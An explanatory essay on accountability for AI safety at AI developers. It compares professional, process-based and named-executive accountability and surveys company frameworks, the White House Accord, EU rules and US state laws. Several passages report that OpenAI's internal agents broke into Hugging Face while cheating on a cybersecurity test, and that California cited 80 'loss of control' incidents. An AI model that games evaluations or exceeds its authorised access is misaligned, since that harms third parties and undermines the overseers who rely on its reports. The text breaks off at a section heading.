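# Professional and process-based accountability for safety at AI developers

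## What accountability for safety means at an AI developer

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Accountability for safety means that such a company, or particular people in it, must explain decisions about a model's dangers to someone entitled to ask, and must face the consequences if those decisions were bad. Hospitals, airlines and banks have had such arrangements for decades, but AI developers are still putting theirs together. People disagree about whether accountability should rest mainly with individual professionals, with the organisation and its procedures, or with named executives who answer for the procedures.

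### The decisions and the people who take them

Four decisions matter most:

- whether to go on training a model that has begun to show a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems;
- whether to use a model inside the company before anyone outside has it;
- whether to release it, and with what safeguards;
- how to respond to an incident, which can mean restricting the model, withdrawing it or telling the authorities.

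A model can do harm well before its release, the stage that draws the most attention. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points to misuse by insiders, theft of the model and harmful actions by autonomous systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A company with controls only on the release decision would have had none in place when this happened.

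Researchers and engineers train the model and are often the first to notice something odd. A safety team tests for dangerous abilities and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Product managers want the model released on time. Executives settle conflicts between these groups, and the board of directors oversees the executives. The developer's safety framework connects these roles through a published policy on which risks the company tests for, what safeguards each level of risk requires and who decides.

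A framework works through controls, which are measures meant to prevent or detect a failure, such as a required test or a limit on who can access the model. The most important controls for the four decisions are those Gomez and colleagues list as release gates, escalation and override. Release gates are points at which work stops until somebody approves it. Escalation is the route by which a worried employee raises a problem with more senior staff. Override rules set out who may go ahead despite a failed check.

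### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability are distinct, although people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. Responsibility is about whose task something is. The engineer assigned to run a test is responsible for running it properly. Accountability is about who must explain what happened and face consequences. Liability is narrower and concerns who must pay or be punished under the law. The three can fall on different parties. If an engineer botches a test, the head of safety may have to explain the failure to the board, and the company may have to pay the damages.

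The political scientist Mark Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever receives the account. The actor tells the forum what it did. The forum can then ask questions, dispute the answers and pass judgement, and an unfavourable one may lead to a sanction. Sanctions can be formal, such as fines or disciplinary measures, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens does not count a process as accountability unless the forum can question and judge the actor, so a company that publishes a safety report but takes no questions is not accountable to the report's readers.

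Bovens was writing about public officials, and his test of *public* accountability also requires that outsiders have access to the account. A safety lead who privately explains a decision to the chief executive is accountable to a superior, but the public gets nothing directly from that explanation. Bovens still regards this internal accountability as indispensable to all the external forms.

Having to explain a decision is also different from being to blame for it. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues) covers AI in things like vehicles and medical software, where some risk always remains however careful the engineers are. It therefore defines moral responsibility as answerability. A person is answerable for a decision if it makes sense to ask them for reasons, and whether they are to blame depends on how good those reasons are.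 Dubnick's *Accountability and ethics* (2003) similarly treats answerability, blameworthiness, liability and attributability (whether the act was the person's own) as separate forms of accountability. On this view, an AI developer could require its safety lead to justify every release without threatening to punish the lead for every accident.

### Professional and process-based accountability

Bovens classifies accountability by whom an actor answers to and for what. Two more questions, who sets the standard and who bears the sanction, are enough to distinguish the rival approaches to AI safety.

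Under professional accountability, individuals answer for meeting their profession's standards, whatever their employer wants. In medicine, for example, the profession sets standards in codes that bind every member. Doctors answer to peers, usually on a disciplinary tribunal, and sometimes to a court. The tribunal examines the doctor's own judgement and conduct, and the doctor bears any sanction, up to loss of the right to practise. An engineer at an AI developer needs no licence to train or test a model, so anyone who wants this approach for AI has to say who would set the standards and establish the tribunal.

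Process-based accountability holds the organisation accountable, rather than an individual professional such as a doctor. The company is judged against a system of rules, controls, records and checks that it writes for itself within applicable laws and industry standards. It answers to its board, auditors and regulators, who examine whether the controls exist, whether they work and whether staff followed them. If the system was missing or ignored, the company bears the sanction, such as a fine, a lost contract or an order to stop. An employee who faithfully followed a bad procedure may not be held accountable.

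Under named-executive accountability, the process is still examined, but a specified senior person bears the sanction. That person answers personally for whether the process works, including the parts that other people run.

These distinctions go back to earlier research on government. Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, a paper on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, separated four types of accountability: bureaucratic, legal, professional and political. According to teaching notes from the University of North Carolina Wilmington, the types differ by whether control over the agency comes from inside or outside and whether that control is tight or loose. Bureaucratic accountability is tight control from inside, through superiors and rules. Legal accountability is tight control from outside, through legislators, courts and inspectors. Professional accountability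 is loose control from inside, where managers defer to the experts and expect them to keep to their own standards. Political accountability is loose control from outside, by constituents whose wishes the agency tries to meet.

An AI developer faces versions of all four types of accountability. A research manager enforces the safety framework, a regulator can demand documents, colleagues judge the quality of a researcher's tests, and politicians, customers and the public may want conflicting things. Process-based accountability combines the bureaucratic and legal types, since managers enforce the rules inside the company and outsiders check that they do. More broadly, Romzek and Dubnick argued that when an organisation runs several systems at once, effort spent satisfying one can draw it away from another.

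### The problem of many hands

All of these approaches run into the problem of many hands, which the political philosopher Dennis Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard "even in principle" to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Bovens describes the conduct of organisations as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and releasing an AI model fits this description well. One group chooses the training data, another writes the safety tests, and an executive announces the release date. A committee may have set the pass mark for the tests two years earlier, and half its members may have left since. Bovens sets out four ways in which a forum can respond.

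Holding the organisation itself to account avoids having to trace who did what. But the sanction may come late or hit innocent people, and the staff whose habits caused the failure may never learn the lesson. Holding the person at the top to account is simple, though vital information often reaches that person late or incomplete. Making any one member answer for the whole organisation strikes most people as unjust outside very small groups. Judging each individual by their own contribution is fairest in theory, but it assumes that people inside a hierarchy are free enough to act on their own judgement. Process-based accountability holds the organisation to account, named-executive accountability the person at the top, and professional accountability each individual.

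In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson thinks individuals are excused too easily. He applies two ordinary tests of responsibility: whether the person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether the person acted without ignorance or compulsion. The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because every possible substitute could say the same, leaving nobody responsible. "I didn't know" fails if the ignorance was negligent. To be responsible, an executive who sets strong incentives to finish fast need only have foreseen that the team was likely to skip precautions, not which ones.

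Even so, Thompson concedes that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, all the individual faults together can fall far short of explaining the damage. He proposes that organisations also assign responsibility in advance, by appointing specific people to monitor the organisation's structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when they see a defect. If those people fail to do this, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster.

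Such overseers need to be both independent and well informed, and Thompson admits that these requirements conflict. Useful knowledge of an organisation comes largely from years spent inside it and from friends there who share information. Independence means freedom from ties of pay, career, ownership or friendship that could bias a reviewer's judgement or reporting. Anyone who designs a check on an AI developer has to trade independence against knowledge.

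### Who checks the work

Large companies commonly divide the handling of risk according to the Three Lines Model. It comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, the professional body for people who audit their own organisations. The lines are roles that run at the same time, and the numbers do not stand for an order of events. Applied to an AI developer they look roughly like this:

| Line | Who, at an AI developer | What they do | Report to |
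|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research, engineering and product teams | Own the risks; design and run the controls | Executives |
| Second | Safety, security and compliance specialists | Give expert support; monitor and challenge the first line | Executives, sometimes also the board |
| Third | Internal audit | Tests whether the controls and the oversight of risk work | The board |

The board sits above the lines. External auditors and regulators stand outside them.

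The model has changed over time, and its second line is the awkward part to define. The 2013 version described risk and compliance staff as overseers of the first line. A refreshed version replaced the previous position paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026). In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk-management writer Norman Marks welcomes the new description of the second line as a source of expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. But he complains that it now fits almost anybody. Information security staff, for example, both run controls and advise on them.

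The complaint also applies to AI developers. A safety team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and then judges whether the refusals are reliable, is doing first-line and second-line work on the same model. The earlier IIA paper allowed the two to be combined but warned that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to.

Several kinds of check can be added to this structure, and people often confuse them. Internal review is any check of safety work by employees who did not do that work. For example, a researcher from another team might rerun a colleague's tests. Both of them may well report to an executive who wants the model released.

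Internal audit is a standing function that tests whether controls work and reports to the board, not to the managers it examines. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that many writers on AI use the phrase loosely for any audit by insiders. The stricter sense is worth keeping because it includes specific protections. Under the IIA model, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, and the auditors have free access to people and data and do not vouch for activities they recently ran. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company can outsource the work.

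In an external audit, an outside body assesses a company's safety claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have secure access to non-public material and to examine how a company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. They want audits to go beyond the model because risk also arises from hardware and company governance, so a sound test of one component can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole.

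An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the developer, with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such arrangements in 2026, and leading developers also committed to external auditors in the White House Accord that year. How much access is enough remains in dispute. OpenAI's description, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved copies of models and talks with the researchers responsible. Critics told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. One evaluator, Apollo Research, must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI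 replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

What a board, a regulator or the public wants from all this checking is assurance: justified confidence that a safety claim is true.

### An invented release case

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a new model in nine days, but the model has failed 3 of its 40 safety tests. The product lead says the tests are faulty, and the safety lead disagrees.

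Who decides whether the release goes ahead? Who checks which of the two is right? And who answers for any harm the model does if the company releases it?

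## How companies and laws assign responsibility for safety now

In the hypothetical release case, the decision at Anthropic would fall to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for implementing the company's safety framework. At OpenAI, the company's leadership would decide, with advice from an internal committee. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly let companies choose who decides. Their laws require companies to have written procedures and publish at least part of them, and from 2028 Illinois will also require an outside audit.

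### Anthropic

Anthropic's current rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version of the year. The main record it requires is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers every model the company has released, as well as models used only internally if they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports.

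In-house specialists assess the risks and write the report. Other employees check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the feedback, and decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board.

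So the board normally learns of a decision after the two decision-makers have made it. But it also sees what critics inside the company wrote, which makes it harder for the decision-makers to present a disputed judgement as unanimous.

The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if what the policy calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision. This is the argument that Anthropic can go ahead because its own models add little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. A company under competitive pressure will find the argument tempting, so the extra approval is well placed. But the policy leaves judgement calls on its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who therefore has a large say in whether the argument played a "major role" and so whether the officer's own decision needs the extra approval.

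The officer also approves relevant decisions on training and deployment, reviews major contracts, proposes changes to the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and handles reports that staff have broken the rules. This role is the closest thing in Anthropic's framework to a named owner of risk, but the policy names an office rather than an individual and sets no penalty for doing the job badly. It also combines roles that the Three Lines Model is meant to keep separate, since the officer approves a release and then oversees whether the approval followed the policy. Anthropic partly allows for this by requiring that a complaint about the officer's own conduct reach at least one board member.

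The first of two outside checks is a review of the Risk Report by an external organisation, which publishes its comments. Anthropic must arrange this review only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and omits so much from its public version that an outside reader could not judge the conclusions. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log.

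The conditions for reviewers are unusually specific. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them can have no financial interest in Anthropic. These people also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. A reviewer's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. The last condition is the hardest to meet because the field has few customers.

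The timing of the outside review is weaker. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. It hopes to move their review ahead of the board's and may later require this. Risk Reports also follow their own schedule, not that of model releases, although Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In the invented case, where the release is nine days away, outside comments would probably arrive after it.

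In the second outside check, a third party examines about once a year whether Anthropic kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review. The reviewer could establish that the right people read the right documents before approving the release, but would not assess whether the three failed tests mattered.

At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions and can object if the public version hides too much. Anthropic has begun to use its own model as a critic, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section with Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch errors, but no one can hold a model accountable for those it misses.

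The biggest change of 2026 was to the standard that all these people apply. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that pledge in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and describes many of its own targets as public goals, not hard commitments. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable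 model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

Under the old policy, an outsider could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the promised safeguards were in place, but the new policy requires judging the quality of a long argument, which takes more expertise and leaves more room for honest disagreement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who are responsible for meeting the policy's standard, also draft changes to it, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

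### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. An appendix defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and gives the board the power to reverse a decision.

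The advisory group works from two documents, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the group judges the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In the invented case, the group might well side with the safety lead. The leadership could release the model anyway, and it would then be up to the board committee to notice and act.

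The framework's requirements depend on the model's rating. OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High for some danger until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a model rated Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical level, for cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the previous month OpenAI had paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for deployment. It had also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from automatic scores. These costly steps are some evidence that company frameworks can constrain developers. But OpenAI took them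 shortly after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it is hard to say how much they were due to the framework and how much to embarrassment.

OpenAI said at the same time that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had just disbanded the Preparedness team behind the framework in late July and divided that team's work on assessing the most severe risks among other groups, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian report citing the Financial Times. The evaluations continue and the framework still applies. But when several teams each hold part of a duty, it is harder to say who should have noticed a gap between them, which is an example of Thompson's problem of many hands.

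A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. Its section on allocating responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks for EU purposes. The section names no executive as the owner of any particular risk.

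The rules for revising the framework do include individual job titles. The head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel can all propose changes, as can the Safety Advisory Group and the executive leadership. OpenAI's lawyers run the process and decide which changes are necessary. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. This process should keep the company's paperwork in line with the law, but it does less to identify a person who must explain a bad release.

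The same framework does require OpenAI to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. If a model later causes harm, an investigator could compare the harm with those conditions.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI went much further towards individual duties, though only for one stage of the work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an aspiration and admits that it is difficult to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

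The procedure has several steps, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, sets out in detail:

1. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety case. It covers how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the company confines the model and how it monitors the run.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
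3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem undermines the safety case, a prepared plan takes effect to pause all the runs that depend on it.

At OpenAI, the senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for responding to any incident, and the company considers this responsibility in performance reviews. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors are to have enough access to verify it.

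Because each reviewer has a veto, one objection would have been enough, so no reviewer can say that objecting would have made no difference. A member of a committee that only advises could plausibly say this. Thompson's argument against "someone else would have" therefore applies especially strongly to reviewers with vetoes.

The guidelines have two large limits. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or its release to the public, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. The head of safety could therefore stop a training run but would have no equivalent veto over the hypothetical release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, does describe a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next,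 but it leaves open whether the Safety Advisory Group will look at any given decision.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that the other three developers published in 2025 were looser on this point. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version left "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve response plans and gave three internal councils as examples, including its AGI Safety Council. Meta's framework, published the same month, described a leadership team that could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Neither framework made one identifiable person accountable for a category of risk.

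xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, came closest to that idea. In its framework of August 2025 it stated an intention to designate "risk owners", who would be responsible for proactively reducing the risks it had identified. An owner of this kind would give a board or a regulator someone to question. But xAI expressed only an intention, and the title of owner means little unless the person also has the power to delay a release.

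### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which all six companies made the same promises. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of safety oversight. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the model from hacking into systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these groups and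 makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The structure resembles the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added, but the second layer is ambiguous. If the internal team reports directly to the board committee and only tests the controls, it is close to an internal audit function. But according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the team's job is also to fix any issues, which means it would be checking its own repairs. Each company can choose either reading and still claim to have kept the promise.

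The Accord is voluntary and has no legal weight, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It describes what companies "should" do and acknowledges that the measures might one day become law. The executives signed in person, but the commitments belong to their companies, and nothing in the Accord makes the executives personally answerable if their companies miss one.

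It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement that CNA quotes.

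Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is a date for hiring the auditors but no deadline for them to finish their work. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the internal standards against which they might assess the controls. Starting early could help if the auditors point out what the standards lack, but a company could also draft standards to match what it already does and show those to its auditor.

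Some signatories had already taken steps in this direction. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November and tied them to its Accord commitments.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU has the most detailed public rules on who should be responsible for what inside an AI developer. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

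Under Commitment 8 of that chapter, a developer has to define responsibilities for severe risks at every level of the organisation, give the people concerned adequate resources and promote a healthy attitude to risk among staff. The Code distinguishes four responsibilities and describes an allocation that regulators will presume to be sufficient:

- *Oversight* goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
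- *Ownership* goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They pass parts of it down to the managers under them.
- *Support and monitoring* goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities.
- *Assurance* goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or its equivalent behind them and outside assurance where appropriate.

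In the invented case, this would make the head of product, who wants the release, an owner of the risk too, so they could not leave safety to the safety team. A second executive, with no product to launch, would monitor the decision, and a third person would tell the board whether the arrangement worked.

The Code has the clearest version of named-executive accountability in any of the current rules, but it does not penalize executives personally. It gives them duties inside the company, while the AI Act's fines fall on the provider of the model. These fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies also have leeway in what they disclose. OpenAI's public framework names the Irish board as the oversight body but does not assign the other three responsibilities to anyone by title. The full version may do so, but only a summary is public.

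### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's internal governance for carrying it out and its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law does not require a safety officer, a board committee or an audit. A company that rarely uses outside assessors can comply by describing that practice accurately.

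A developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework or makes materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can then seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

A published promise thus becomes enforceable, which is an improvement on a voluntary policy. But the same rule gives companies a reason to word their promises cautiously, because a company can be penalised for ignoring a fixed pass mark for release but will seldom be penalised if it has promised only a "holistic judgement". The law therefore depends heavily on how specific companies are willing to be. This incentive does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI chose their flexible wording for legal reasons, and Anthropic has given other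 reasons for its changes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The duty falls on the developer, and the audit gives the state a source of information other than the company's own account. Much depends on how "independent" is defined. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers show that a definition has to cover investments, personal relationships and dependence on the industry for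 income.

In October 2026, California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring note. Illinois requires the audit itself. If other states adopt both measures, AI auditing could become a profession with its own entry standards before AI safety engineering does.

In late October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation, so it would turn much of the Accord into law, but it currently imposes no duties.

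Governments can also sue even when no rule assigns responsibility. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI as a company over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused OpenAI of a culture that put growth ahead of safety and accountability.

### Where the duties fall

| Instrument | Person or body named | Record required | Who checks | Who bears the sanction |
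|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board and trust approve in one case | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Staff; external reviewers in some cases; yearly outside review of procedure | None specified |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group advises; leadership decides | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Board's Safety and Security Committee | None specified |
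| OpenAI's training guidelines (not yet fully in practice) | Senior leader of the run; reviewers with vetoes | Safety case and dissent report | Another team, senior leaders, board committee, auditors | The senior leader, through performance reviews |
| White House Accord | Internal team; independent board committee | Reports to the board committee | External auditor or evaluator | Nobody; voluntary |
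| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Board committee; executives for ownership, monitoring and assurance | Written framework with defined responsibilities | Internal and external assurance; European Commission | The company, under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | None by title | Published framework; incident reports | State attorney general | The company |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | None by title | Published framework; incident reports | State authorities | The company |
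| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Independent auditor | Annual audit | The auditor and the state | The company |

Accountability is mainly process-based. Every legal penalty falls on a company, and the only instrument under which an individual can be penalized is a set of guidelines that OpenAI wrote for itself, under which it judges its own employees. Several of the arrangements name executives, but mainly as people who must make or review a decision. Their boards determine the consequences if they decide badly.

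Professional accountability is missing. No instrument provides for a body of peers to review a safety lead's conduct, and none gives the lead a standard written by anyone other than the employer to invoke against the employer. In the invented case, the safety lead could cite the company's framework, appeal to the board or report a breach. If the framework permitted the release, the lead could object only on the basis of personal judgement.

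## The case for individual professional accountability

A safety lead at an AI developer, unlike a doctor or a structural engineer, has no professional duty that overrides the employer's wishes. Advocates of such a duty expect that a company under pressure to release a model will relax safety rules it writes and enforces itself, so they want at least one person involved in the decision to be accountable to someone outside the company.

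In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) blames harmful AI on engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. One of her examples is the rush in 2020 to build AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 and predicting its course. Some teams built, tested and deployed a tool within four weeks. Researchers later examined 62 of the models and found none fit for clinical use, and reviews of such tools found basic errors in training and testing. In a licensed profession these errors would be malpractice, and Sharma expects that engineers would hesitate to sell such tools to a hospital. The Covid tools are an easy case, though, because a competent colleague could have spotted the mistakes, whereas competent engineers often disagree about whether an advanced model's safeguards will hold.

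### Entry and the code

A profession begins with controlled entry. The law reserves certain work for licence holders, and a licensing board decides what they must study and which exams they must pass. According to Sharma, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write, and patients filed a wave of lawsuits over bad treatment. Doctors then campaigned for compulsory licences, while medical schools lengthened their courses and introduced hard entrance exams. AI developers already hire very able people, so a licence would probably improve competence less than it did in medicine. The threat of losing the licence would matter more than its effect on competence.

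Professional accountability also includes a code that puts the public above the employer. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) gives the example of in-house solicitors, whose only client is the company they work for. In England and Wales, they must follow the principles that protect the wider public when these conflict with the client's interests.

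Computing has professional codes too, but hardly any means of enforcing them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, and doubted that they would work as well as those of medical ethics. AI development lacks medicine's common aim, its duty to put the patient first, its long history of settled norms, its proven methods for turning principles into practice, and its legal and professional penalties. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, can expel a member who breaks its code, but the member can go on writing software.

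*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes an experiment by McNamara and colleagues that supports Mittelstadt's doubts. The researchers gave ethical dilemmas from software work to 63 students and 105 professional developers, and found no evidence that the ACM's code influenced their answers. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, the surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) makes the simplest proposal, an oath for AI engineers. These findings count against it, because an oath is just another code if engineers have no licence to lose.

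Part of Mittelstadt's comparison is too pessimistic. Like AI developers, structural engineers have no equivalent of a patient, yet their professional code protects anyone who crosses a bridge. Mittelstadt suggests first licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. But he also wants AI ethics to shift its focus from professionals to organisations, because employers always constrain what developers can do.

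### The signature

The code has the most force at sign-off. Certain work cannot proceed until a licensed professional approves it, and that person is then accountable for it. Civil engineers, for example, approve a final design by putting their personal seal on it.

The profession also uses the seal to address the problem of many hands. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. Sharma recounts that an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistakes. The engineer later argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee disagreed and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for every element of the structure. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, making whoever gives final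 approval responsible for all the work behind it, from the choice of data to the testing.

Under this rule, nobody has to work out which of several hundred people caused a failure before asking someone to explain it. The rule also gives the signer a strong reason to ask awkward questions early. But it is fair only if the signer can realistically check the work. A structural engineer can recalculate the load on a steel rod, but often no single person fully understands an AI system or can predict its behaviour, as Mittelstadt notes. A signer at an AI developer would have to vouch for less, such as that the tests suited the danger and that the evidence supports the safety claim.

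Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues designed a role of this kind, provisionally called the "AI Architect". Two of them, Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, had first suggested it in 2020. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* compared the role to that of a chartered civil engineer certifying a structure. The architect would make sure that someone had examined the datasets properly, and would approve the system at set points in its development and deployment. Most programmers would need no licence, because the law would reserve only the title and the sign-off for licensed architects. A developer with hundreds of engineers might need only a few architects.

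AI systems now write much of the code at AI developers, but a person can still sign for it, just as an engineer can seal plans that someone else drew. The seal means that the engineer directed and checked the work closely enough to answer for it, and American licensing boards punish engineers who stamp plans they did not supervise. The law is also unlikely to accept the AI as an excuse. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Bryan Choi finds little merit in the argument that a model's unpredictable behaviour breaks the chain of responsibility, because the developer chose to release a volatile system without proper controls.

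The volume of AI-written code is a harder problem for professional accountability than its authorship. If AI agents produce more code in a day than a person can read in a year, the signer has to rely on automatic checks, some of them run by other AI systems. The signer is then mostly certifying that the checks were good, which brings professional accountability close to process-based accountability.

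### Discipline and malpractice

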